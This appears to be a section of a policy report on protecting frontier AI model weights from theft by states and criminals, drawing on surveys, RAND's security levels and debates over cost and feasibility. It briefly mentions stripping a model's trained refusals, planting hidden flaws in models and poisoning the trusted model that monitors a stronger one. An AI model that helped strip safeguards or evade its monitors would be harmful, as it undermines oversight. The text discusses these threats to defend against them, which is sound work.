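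A thief would need less skill to run the copy than to improve on it. Removing the model's trained refusals is cheap, and Banerjee lists misusing a model without them for mass surveillance or weapons development among the reasons to steal one. But Banerjee thinks the weights alone would teach a thief little beyond the model's architecture, though RAND notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. Banerjee also suggests that if a lab had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief could extract the lab's secrets by questioning it. One reader doubted that current models contain such secrets.

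A thief who steals only the weights therefore catches up once and then starts falling behind again, unless the model can do much of the research itself. This renewed gap would limit the damage, but Banerjee points out that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. In that case the careful developer loses its lead and much of its ability to build a new one.

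### Whether the victim is the more careful party

Karnofsky stipulated that Magma is careful, and said he was assuming a rosy setup. A later essay, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, also uses the name Magma for its "responsible AI developer". Real companies have to show that they are careful, and Karnofsky gave reasons to doubt their word. He warned that a developer deciding whether to deploy could easily persuade itself that its own systems were safer than other people's. When a company presented a decision as good for humanity, he often asked himself whether simply wanting to succeed commercially would justify it equally well.

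There is still some reason to expect a thief to be less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage frontier companies to deploy models safely. Karnofsky said in 2025 that the United States probably had a higher density of AI workers concerned about safety, although he thought that could change. Neither point shows that every state would be reckless. A government that feared losing control of a stolen system might test it for longer than a company under pressure from customers would.

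Even a thief as careful as the developer would add some danger. Two organisations would be deciding when the system was safe enough, and a mistake by either could be catastrophic. Each would also know or suspect that the other might deploy first. The added danger is smaller if the main flaw is in the weights, since both copies would share it.

The argument also assumes that the careful developer would spend its lead on safety, which now looks less likely than the assumption about thieves. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 that he did not believe a safety policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The company argued that falling behind less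 careful rivals would be bad for safety. The same reasoning makes a lead valuable, but it also counts against using the lead to wait. If a developer would have deployed after one month anyway, a thief who deploys after one month has not deprived it of eight months of safety work. The theft still puts the model in more hands, but that is a different harm from the one in the example.

### How long a stolen copy keeps its value

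A stolen model falls behind as its developer trains better ones, and its value also depends on how much better it is than models the thief could download for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier. Banerjee concludes that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen frontier model is not worth much more than a free one. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but Banerjee was unsure that the model would be worth the money.

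The average gap understates what a thief would gain in some of the more dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with the four months it had found overall. Britain's AI safety institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

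Unreleased models are worth more to a thief, especially if they speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could do a year's work in about ten weeks, provided it had the computing power. The theft alone would not put that country ahead, because OpenAI would be working at least as fast, but it would remove most of the delay that Karnofsky wanted careful developers to use. A state would also have good reason to keep such a theft secret. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and lead the lab to tighten its security against further thefts.

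Nevo's point about mass harm applies here too. A model capable of causing it remains capable when a better one appears. Later models reduce the danger only if their owners can use them for defence, by patching the holes that the stolen copy would exploit or by detecting what it does. Karnofsky hoped for this, but he conceded that dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times as many resources behind them. Delaying theft helps a lot if defence works, because a stolen copy then loses its value within months. Otherwise, a single theft of a sufficiently capable model is enough to make mass harm possible whenever it happens, and so is the release of an equally capable open-weight model a few months later.

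## How high AI safety strategists ranked security, 2022–2023

Karnofsky listed strong security as one of four ways AI companies could help, which shows that he thought it worth doing but not what he would have given up for it. Between October 2022 and October 2023, people working on AI governance produced two large surveys and several longer lists, but hardly any of these required a choice between security and something else.

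### The GovAI survey

The most detailed public figures come from a GovAI survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). GovAI invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They had to respond to 30 statements about what AGI labs should do, and could respond to 20 more. "AGI labs" meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and companies doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know", which was left out of the average.

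The table shows the statements that bear most directly on security, with the highest- and lowest-scoring practices for comparison.

| Practice | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean | Rank of 50 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98.0% | 92.2% | 1.90 | 1 | 51 |
| Security incident response plan | 97.4% | 79.5% | 1.74 | 8 | 39 |
| Protection against espionage | 97.4% | 71.1% | 1.63 | 15 | 38 |
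| Sharing security information with other labs | 92.1% | 52.6% | 1.49 | 20 | 38 |
| Security standards | 78.4% | 60.8% | 1.48 | 21 | 51 |
| Two people for critical decisions | 84.2% | 52.6% | 1.43 | 23 | 38 |
| Military-grade information security | 88.2% | 58.8% | 1.40 | 25 | 51 |
| Background checks | 81.6% | 50.0% | 1.33 | 32 | 38 |
| Tracking model weights | 76.9% | 46.2% | 1.31 | 35 | 39 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 10.5% | 0.44 | 50 | 38 |

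The military-grade statement comes closest to what Ladish and Heim had asked for a year earlier. Under it, security at these labs "should be proportional to the capabilities of their models", "eventually matching or exceeding ...", for example by being "sufficient to defend against nation states". Of the 51 respondents, 45 agreed and three disagreed.

The word "eventually" meant that people could agree with this and still want very different things. One respondent might have wanted labs to start work on such defences that summer, while another might have thought only that a system capable of ending civilisation should be well guarded if anybody ever builds one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they set no dates for any of the practices, and that some respondents may have read the statements as applying to the present and others to the approach to AGI. If the strongest defences take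 five years to develop, as RAND later estimated, a lab needs to know when its advisers meant the work to start.

The espionage statement scored higher, but it was also easier to accept. Respondents were asked whether labs should take "adequate measures" against state-sponsored or industrial espionage, and few people would oppose that. The statement also covered spying by commercial rivals, which any technology company has reason to prevent. Because it was optional and 13 people did not answer it, the nine-point gap in agreement between the two statements is only a rough guide to how many respondents wanted protection from spies but did not endorse the standard of an intelligence agency.

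The figure for security standards is low because seven respondents, or 13.7%, answered "I don't know". Of the 44 who gave an opinion, 40 (91%) agreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the examples in the statement were too specific. One was ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. The "I don't know" answers suggest that some of these experts knew more about AI governance than about security.

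The statement about a system for tracking every copy of a model's weights also drew more neutral responses (five) than disagreement (one), and three people did not know. It was the only one of the 50 statements to mention weights. No statement was directly about whether labs should protect weights from theft.

### Why 88% agreement says little about priority

Respondents rated each statement separately, so they could strongly agree with all 50, and many nearly did. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement, and a majority agreed with every practice except notifying other labs. Military-grade security, with 88.2% agreement and a mean score of 1.40, was about as popular as the average practice, which had 85.2% agreement and a mean score of 1.39. Schuett and colleagues thought their abstract wording had probably raised agreement throughout. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes,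 or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

Ranking the practices by mean score doesn't solve this problem, because the mean mostly reflects how few people had doubts. Suppose ten people rate two practices. Seven think the first is the most important thing a lab can do, and three are neutral. All ten strongly agree with the second, which they consider sensible but minor. The first practice scores 1.4 and the second scores 2, although most of the group considers the first far more important. Something like this may explain why a plan for responding to security incidents came eighth, well ahead of protection against espionage, since a response plan costs little and nearly every large company has one.

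The exact rank is also uncertain. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% range around the military-grade score would run from about 1.13 to 1.67. Thirty of the 50 practices, from 13th place to 42nd, had averages within that range.

Civil society respondents gave military-grade security an average of 1.73, joint sixth on their list. Lab staff gave it 1.28, 34th on theirs, even though they agreed with the 50 practices as a whole more than the other groups did. This gap is weak evidence that the people who would have to work under the restrictions liked them less. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single statement, and the gap depends on very few people. Only one set of answers fits the published averages, error margins and totals, and in it all three of the people who disagreed worked at labs. Without them, the lab average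 would be about 1.68, slightly above the 1.59 for academics and civil society combined.

The survey did not collect reasons, so it is unclear why those three disagreed. They may have thought such security was unnecessary, impossible for a company to achieve, or harmful to research.

The survey is better evidence of how few specialists opposed strong security than of how highly they ranked it. In spring 2023, hardly anyone in this group rejected the idea that labs should one day be as secure as intelligence agencies. A critic of Ladish and Heim could still argue that security was a much lower priority than other work.

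Security was also absent from the findings that GovAI publicised. *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for GovAI's blog, highlighted risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders probe it for faults. The full paper's advice to labs likewise singled out audits, capability tests and risk management. Respondents suggested 50 additional practices, one of which was to run simulated cyber attacks on the lab's own systems. The original list may have covered security well enough that few respondents saw a need to add more security practices.

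### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April 2023, nine days before the GovAI survey opened, listed policies that Muehlhauser thought would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A shorter list can be better evidence of priorities, because its author has to leave things out. Two of the twelve policies were about security. One would require developers of frontier models to have "extra-stringent" cyber, physical and personnel security from training onwards. The other would fund research into defensive information security. Muehlhauser thought that even untargeted funding would help, but that the government could also direct it to the systems labs use to develop and run their models.

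Muehlhauser said his twelve policies were in no particular order, so listing the security requirement fifth and research funding eighth doesn't show which he thought more important. His selection tells us a little more about his priorities, because a footnote names policies he deliberately left out, including subsidies for chip factories, a national research cloud and new international institutions. Two years earlier he had mentioned a developer's defences only in a footnote, but he now tentatively recommended that the government make them compulsory.

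Several of the other ideas relate to theft. Export controls would restrict the transfer of the most capable models to anyone abroad, and Muehlhauser also wanted some limits on customer access to hinder distillation. An exemption from competition law would let developers work together on safety and security. Clearer liability would hold companies responsible for harm caused by negligent security, giving them a reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

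These policies depend on one another, so ranking them is less useful than it sounds. He wrote that security requirements would be hard to implement without a licensing system for frontier models, presumably because a regulator can't inspect a company it doesn't know is training such a model. Licensing depends on tracking large collections of chips, since otherwise a developer could train on undeclared ones. Controls on exporting models would do little good if a foreign state could steal them. A government that adopted only the top three items on a ranked list might end up with rules that don't work without the fourth.

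He wrote that the opinions were his own, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post was not meant to convince anyone. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. The seat gave him a view of one lab's affairs, but it also tied him to a company that would be subject to these rules.

### Ratings that stayed mostly private

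Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* came closer to asking about priority. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the think tank, which invited 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 AI governance goals, what goals they would add, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and when they expected transformative AI. It also asked for their "theory of victory", their overall plan for how humanity could get through the development of transformative AI safely.

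Asking about funding at least reminds respondents that goals cost money, although they could still favour funding all 53. The public announcement gives none of the ratings. Rethink Priorities kept the results in a folder, at first only for people who requested access, and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy. The survey therefore can't support any public claim about how high or low security ranked.

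Its results also became outdated quickly. One of the people who worked on it later commented that the survey predated ChatGPT and other events that had changed what was politically possible, so it might seem to have odd omissions. According to the same comment, Rethink Priorities knew of two training programmes that had put the report on their reading lists. Its ratings may therefore have shaped what newcomers thought was important.

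Abi Olvera, working with the same think tank, compiled a database of 443 policy ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023, with five-point ratings for expected impact and feasibility. The ratings could in principle show how security compared with other ideas, but Olvera restricted access to people working in the field and warned that most of the ratings were quick guesses. She also asked users not to cite an idea's inclusion as a sign of support, since some entries might be useless or harmful. The Rethink Priorities survey was one of the database's largest sources, so an idea's appearance in both is not independent evidence of support.

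Many of the other entries came from private documents, so the public record may understate how much strategists thought about theft. It may equally omit a good deal of doubt.

### Other lists, and what a real ranking would need

In October 2023, before its AI summit, the British government asked seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including security, which covered the protection of model weights. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had helped to found, judged most of these requests to be fine. The omission that stood out was independent risk assessment, which still needed advocates at a time when nobody had to argue for putting security on the government's list.

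80,000 Hours had made information security one of its priority career paths that April. This is slightly stronger evidence than agreement with a statement, because a person can follow only one or two careers. It doesn't show how many people the organisation would have moved from alignment research into security.

Later surveys came closer to measuring that kind of trade-off. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts to rate measures and choose their preferred combinations. The leading measures had more than 60% agreement in each of four areas of risk, and more than 40% of the experts included them in their preferred combinations. The experts stressed external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency, so security was not among the main principles there either.

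*Expert Survey* (2025) rated the importance of a research field separately from how much progress researchers could make in it. Its respondents rated some areas of applied security as important but not very tractable. That combination would not show up in GovAI's results, because a person who thought state-proof security was vital but hopeless might have agreed, disagreed or chosen the middle of the scale. The later answers came from different people, so they can't establish what GovAI's respondents thought in 2023, but they show why a middling score is hard to interpret.

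### Who the respondents were

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing experts for their knowledge and availability. They acknowledge that the sample was probably biased towards people they already knew. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at labs and were therefore giving opinions on how their own employers should behave. They answered as individuals, and their agreement did not commit the labs to anything.

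The survey's authors and respondents also overlapped with the people who had issued the warnings. Heim was among the survey's authors, along with Markus Anderljung, who had commented on Ladish and Heim's essay. The survey thanks Ladish, among others, for suggestions. The respondents who agreed to be named include Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of RAND, which was then studying how to secure model weights. *AI Governance & Strategy*, a March 2023 list of priority areas drawn from conversations with governance professionals, also thanks Heim and Ladish for feedback.

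Counting these sources as separate endorsements of lab security would count some of the same people several times. Muehlhauser, for example, commented on the 2022 essay, answered the GovAI survey, wrote the twelve ideas, and worked for the funder that had commissioned one survey and supported the institute behind the other.

The double counting hardly affects the GovAI percentages. If Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both agreed with the military-grade statement, leaving them out lowers its support from 88.2% to 87.8%. Shared influences matter more, since people who read the same essays, attend the same workshops and depend on the same funder may all be wrong in the same way. The result also depends on who chose to answer. If none of the 41 people who did not reply would have agreed, support would have been 49%, though that is very unlikely.

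The sample's narrow professional range is a bigger limitation for this question. Schuett and colleagues looked mainly for people with a record in AI safety and governance, and suggested that later surveys add specialists from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. No respondent gave government as their sector. Most of those asked whether a private company should match an intelligence agency's security therefore studied or built AI, and few would have known from experience how such an agency protects its secrets or how often it fails.

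## The view that companies cannot stop state attackers alone

Soon after Ladish and Heim published their essay in May 2022, readers pointed out that even intelligence agencies sometimes fail to protect their own secrets. These readers accepted that states would try to steal from the labs and that a theft would be dangerous, but they doubted that a private company could prevent one, however hard it tried.

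### The replies of 2022

One EA Forum reader thought labs could become secure enough to defeat most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from stealing at least the source code. The reader thought these states had too many ways in, including employees who switch sides and compromised suppliers. Another reader doubted that even the largest technology companies could hold off a motivated attacker linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

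On LessWrong, the reader who had worked at two large technology companies thought a lab probably could not stop a state without a state's help. Even the NSA and the CIA had not fully managed to catch moles (insiders secretly working for someone else). The reader thought truly secure infrastructure would run on hardware that the organisation designed, manufactured and operated itself, with its own software mathematically proven to behave as intended. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from M out of N people, with M larger than the worst-case number of moles.

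Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of disloyalty, shows how much the approval rule can reduce the risk of a leak. If any one of them can copy the weights, the chance of a leak is 64%. If a copy needs three approvals, at least three of the 50 must be disloyal, and the chance of that is about 8%. With only ten possible approvers, it falls below 0.1%. But a state would target the approvers rather than recruit at random, or it would break into the software that counts the approvals, which would require no disloyal employees. This is why the reader wanted verified software and trusted hardware underneath the rule.

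The two large companies did not meet this standard themselves. They trusted Intel and AMD not to have compromised the processors, though they ran their own firmware on most other components. A 2025 forum essay pointed out that a new tool built in-house has far fewer users to come across its flaws than popular public software does. A company that hires many engineers to write replacements also has more people who could plant a flaw on purpose. A lab that followed the 2022 recipe in a hurry might be easier to break into for its first few years.

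The EA Forum reader who saw no way to protect source code suspected that treaties, or something like mutually assured destruction, would have to restrain the major states. Ladish replied that he thought security against state attackers was possible with the right resources, but that he might be wrong. He wanted people to treat it as an "untested hypothesis" and test it. If nobody could secure AGI development, many alignment strategies would fail too, including Karnofsky's plan, which depends on a careful developer keeping its lead.

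That is a good reason to find out whether strong security is possible, but not to expect that it is. The test is also hard to run. By 2024 Ladish thought only governments had attackers good enough to run it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* he said that state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers and can do things that are illegal for a company, such as placing spies among a lab's staff. He also thought hiring law limits how closely a company can screen applicants. He had come to believe SL5 would need heavy government involvement, which is close to what the LessWrong reader had told him two years earlier. But he did not want to hand the problem to the government, which has also been hacked and, he thought, employs fewer of the best defenders than the technology companies do.

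Treaties and deterrence also have a weakness, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never know about the theft. A state that expects to go unnoticed has little to fear from a threat of punishment. Better defences help because they force an attacker into a longer and larger operation, which leaves more traces. *AI Security Priorities* puts deterrence first, but its top ten also includes encrypted computing on protected chips and a tamper-resistant device for the weights, so it evidently does not treat deterrence as a substitute for technical defences.

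### How RAND made the question more precise

In 2022 both sides argued about whether a company could be "secure", but neither defined the word. RAND's work on model weights gave them a common scale. Its 2023 interim report was only about ten pages long, and Ladish called it a teaser for the full study. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the research identified about 40 methods of attack.

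For the final report, published in 2024, RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government specialists in information security. The researchers listed an attack method if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The 38 methods fall into nine groups and range from guessing passwords to seizing the site by military force.

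Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. RAND combined the scores into a rough average and disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted. It generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could feasibly use the method that the defence blocks. Eight methods were feasible for states but probably not for criminals or insiders, so a company that plans only for ordinary threats may never have considered them.

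The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic defences. They therefore show what a state could do to a lightly protected lab, but not how often it would beat a well protected one. RAND relied on the experts' judgement about which stronger defences would be enough.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs | Not set |
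| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Not set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

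### What SL5 would require

RAND's SL5 is much like what the LessWrong reader described. It requires software and hardware to come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source, and engineers to formally verify the key hardware. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Staff may not plug in an outside device to fix a critical fault on that network, even if the service stays down for longer as a result. The lab must also protect its executives and match the safeguards for the American government's most secret information.

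RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all of its measures would probably require help from the national security community. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the obstacle was mostly engineering. For example, labs still lacked a device that would hold the weights and perform only a few permitted operations with them, as security chips already do for encryption keys.

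Even building all this would not guarantee a lab's security. RAND defined the four lower levels as ones that "can likely" stop their attackers, but said only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and had minor differences about SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they were deeply split over whether any defence can stop the strongest states.

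Some of that split may come from different estimates of a state's chance of breaking each layer of defence. If that chance is 50% and the layers are independent, the state gets through SL3's two layers 25% of the time, SL4's four layers 6% of the time and SL5's eight layers 0.4% of the time. If the chance per layer is 80%, the figures become 64%, 41% and 17%. At 95% per layer, the state gets through all eight about 66% of the time. Two experts could therefore agree on every detail of the design and still disagree about whether it works. The attacker's chances are better than these figures if several layers share a supplier or an administrator.

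In a later forum exchange, one participant took "state-proof" to mean an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought SL5 roughly corresponded to that. Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures would give a file in constant use 80% protection for two years. This participant also expected companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain rules and adopt something weaker under the same name, and thought that in that case it would be better to prepare for the aftermath of a theft.

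The lower security levels would still be worth reaching even if a lab could not reach SL5. According to the 2025 forum essay, a leading state that stole a model would not want terrorists to have it either, and might guard its copy. A lab at SL4 could still lose its model to one or two governments, while a lab at SL2 could lose it to a criminal gang that would sell it to anybody.

### Brundage's case for protecting only the weights

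In 2025 Brundage coined the half-joking term "security doomer" for someone who believes either that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers or that doing so is possible but would slow research too much to be worth it.

Brundage concedes much to both. Frontier companies are at most a few months apart, so none of them could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Some traditional security methods would also destroy the advantage they were supposed to protect. For example, American labs can't require everyone to have a security clearance, because many of their essential staff are not citizens.

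Brundage would aim lower, protecting the weights of a few important models very well and giving up on protecting most research secrets. The weights could sit in something like a vault, since almost all work with a model, including most research, can go through an interface that never reveals them. Hardware and software at both ends of every cable would let through only approved kinds of data, and transferring the weights would require several people's consent. Well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in.

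Brundage supports this with two successes, the protection of nuclear weapons and of the master keys behind internet encryption. Neither is a close match for protecting an AI model. Nuclear weapons must be ready for use at any moment, as Brundage notes, but they are almost never used. The encryption keys, as DasSarma objects, are very small. These cases show that people can guard a valuable object for decades, but not that they can do so while it is handling millions of requests a day.

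The limit on outgoing data is a better argument, and its strength depends on how much text a model produces. At about four bytes per token of English text, a model used only by the lab's staff that produced a billion tokens a day would send out about four gigabytes daily. A thief who disguised two terabytes of weights as the model's answers would need 500 days, even if the weights replaced every answer. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out two terabytes in 12 hours, so its owner would need much tighter limits on each site and customer. In a heated debate among RAND's experts, some considered such limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two sides may have had different kinds of service in mind.

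Giving up on protecting research secrets is the weakest part of the plan if Ladish is right that source code matters more than weights. Brundage replies that such secrets are valuable only to someone with the chips to use them, and that chips are easier to control. But controlling chips does little to stop a government with large data centres of its own. RAND is a little more hopeful than Brundage in its 2026 study of research ideas. It sets out five levels of protection for these ideas and notes that the lower levels closely match good practice that most frontier developers may already follow.

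### What strict security would cost safety research

The second "doomer" view does not depend on whether SL5 works. According to the 2025 forum essay, many people in AI badly underestimate how much strict security would slow research, and safety research might suffer more than capabilities research.

Much of the safety work at AI companies consists of experiments on the most capable model available. Researchers try out training methods on it or look for ways around the systems that monitor it. This requires wide access to the newest model, which strict security restricts. Researchers would have to wait for permission to run experiments and use tools. Those who study a model's inner workings would have trouble taking their data out, since it might reveal too much about the weights. Researchers would also see fewer results from other teams, have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, and make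 little use of the newest models as assistants. The last restriction would greatly slow their work once models did research as well as people.

The essay gives no measurements, and some of the loss may be avoidable. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues places only systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for studying a model's inner workings, inside the most protected enclosures. Other experiments run on a wider network that is also cut off from the internet but has looser rules about code. This would spare some researchers the strictest controls, but not those whose work depends most on direct access.

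The essay describes the slowdown from strict security as a minimal sacrifice for anyone building technology that could cause extreme harm. It also warns that a lab could accept this slowdown to protect its weights from theft and still be open to sabotage. Training needs large amounts of outside data, which an attacker could use to corrupt the smaller, trusted model that watches a more capable one. Thiergart and colleagues agree that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

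### Estimates of time and money

RAND's estimate of up to five years and Ladish's guess of a third of a company's budget both date from 2024. Later estimates of the time needed are somewhat shorter. Nevo proposed a national effort over two to three years in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the American think tank IFP. It would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them, followed by full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

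AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the companies' safety policies, wrote in 2025 that reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It based this on impressions from conversations with security specialists. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force aimed to make SL5 available to American labs within three years. In its 2026 draft, the task force gives the date as 2028 or 2029. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the task force's work in its own words, the task force expects that without such an effort SL5 would probably arrive only after AI had begun to automate AI research.

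These figures are less independent than they look, because Nevo led the RAND study, the task force works from RAND's levels, and specialists in this small field talk to one another. The figures also cover only the time needed to make SL5 available, and a lab would still have to decide to use it. They don't include the burden of SL4, though RAND thought even SL4 would require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3.

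RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives the most optimistic finding, that builders could construct SL5 facilities for running finished models today. They would use proven technologies such as the data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It asks for detailed designs and prototypes next. RAND has therefore moved from "currently not possible" in 2024 to possible for one use, but a lab that changes its models and software every day could not work this way.

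Training is harder to secure. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether long-distance links between data centres can withstand attacks by the strongest states. If not, labs would have to move large amounts of data between enclosures on encrypted disks, and might be unable to spread one training run over several sites. In their draft, they also call for chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for some of this protection. Customers can influence such features only early in a chip's design.

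American data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly for AI, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. If "tens of billions" means $30 billion and "hundreds of billions" means $300 billion, the secure facilities would cost about a tenth of one year's investment, so money alone would not rule them out. AI Lab Watch considers slower development the main drawback of SL5.

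### How much delay is worth accepting, and who pays

The sceptics and Ladish disagree about how much protection a given amount of money and delay would provide, and who should bear them. The earlier example of a careful developer gives a rough idea of how much delay is worthwhile. The developer needs nine months for its safety work, and a thief who takes the weights on the first day deploys them after one month. Suppose strict security always prevents the theft but slows the safety work. The table shows how large the slowdown could be before the developer would do better, on average, to leave the weights exposed.

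| Lead over the careless rival | If theft is otherwise certain | If theft is otherwise an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 55% | 38% |
| 7 months | 40% | 25% |
| 4 months | 25% | 14% |

For example, with a 12-month lead, the safety work falls eight months short if theft is certain. It also falls eight months short if security cuts the pace of work by 55%, because nine months of work then takes 20 months.

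These limits are generous to security in some ways, because they are based on the assumptions that it never fails and that it doesn't slow the developer's other research, which would shorten the lead. But they include only lost time, not the harm a thief could do with a stolen weapon designer or hacking tool, which would justify more delay. They also give every month of safety work equal value. Even so, they show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Someone who expects a long lead, a near-certain theft and a modest slowdown will want SL5 as soon as possible, while someone who expects a four-month lead and a slowdown of a third will think it does more harm than good. None of the estimates from 2024 to 2026 includes a measured slowdown, so both positions rest on guesses about the most important number.

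A company that adopts SL5 alone bears the whole delay, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Nevo adds that if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, this would not reduce the developer's peacetime profits. Nevo therefore wants the government to own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Brundage prefers public support for research, tax incentives for chip companies and shared designs for secure interfaces, so that labs do not each have to solve the same problems. *AI Security Priorities* gives sixth place in importance to partnerships for joint investment in measures that no single company could justify commercially.

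Public money can pay for buildings and research, but it can't make up for the time companies lose by improving security. AI Lab Watch argues that the companies would have to deal with this by raising their security together, so that none falls behind the others. But outsiders can't see a company's security, so each company will suspect the others of doing less than they agreed to. An agreement among American labs also wouldn't slow their Chinese competitors, so a government that wanted the labs to accept the delay would have to decide how much of the American lead it was willing to give up.

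## The view that weight theft was the wrong priority

Keeping every state out would take a lab money and time, even if it were possible, and some critics doubted that this was the best use of either. Some of their doubts were factual and concerned how AI capability spreads between developers. Others came from wanting more people to have powerful models, or from distrust of the labs.

### How capability spreads

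In 2022 an EA Forum reader asked Ladish and Heim which secrets were worth keeping. The reader pointed out that most AI research was open, with detailed papers and public code, and that outsiders often quickly reverse-engineered what the labs held back. Good open-source implementations of GPT-3 and of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, already existed. If a rival can build its own version of a model within months, stealing the model saves it only those months.

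Ladish agreed that the leading labs published a lot, but he thought the norms were slowly changing. He remembered OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the weights of GPT-2 as a big step. He expected labs to publish less as the possible misuses became more obvious, and he thought many labs were already irresponsible about what they published.

The reader's point is a stronger argument against guarding ideas than against guarding weights. Even if all the methods are public, a rival still has to pay for the training, and one who can't afford it has a strong reason to steal the weights. A rich state or company can train its own model, so it gains less by stealing one. The objection had some force in 2022 when applied to these richer thieves, who were the ones Ladish and Heim worried about most.

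The LessWrong reader who objected that little AI research spreads through espionage was also talking about ideas. The reader later added that obviously misaligned AIs should not leak, so the two sides disagreed more about research secrets than about finished models.

Espionage may account for a small share of what rivals learn partly because labs publish so much. Suppose, hypothetically, that labs make 100 useful advances in a year and publish 95 of them. Spies can add at most five to what a rival already knows. If the labs publish only 40, spies can add up to 60. The view that weight theft was the wrong priority could therefore have been right about 2022 and still have been poor advice for an industry that was about to become more secretive. A single stolen model also combines the results of many advances, which a count of research ideas would miss.

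Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, without stealing its weights. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of capable models, but did not mention better protection for weights. He was responding to a public letter about open-weight models, so the omission is only weak evidence of how he ranked theft. But if he is right about distillation, a lab can lose much of its lead even if its weights are secure, and theft would remove only the last few months of that lead.

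### Whether spying calms rivals

The EA Forum reader who doubted that labs could protect their source code also thought espionage could have some benefits. Developers might be less tempted to cut corners on safety if they knew their competitors were still far from transformative AI. Spies could also check, imperfectly, whether others were keeping a treaty or informal agreement. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm. Ladish responded only to the doubt about whether labs could protect their code.

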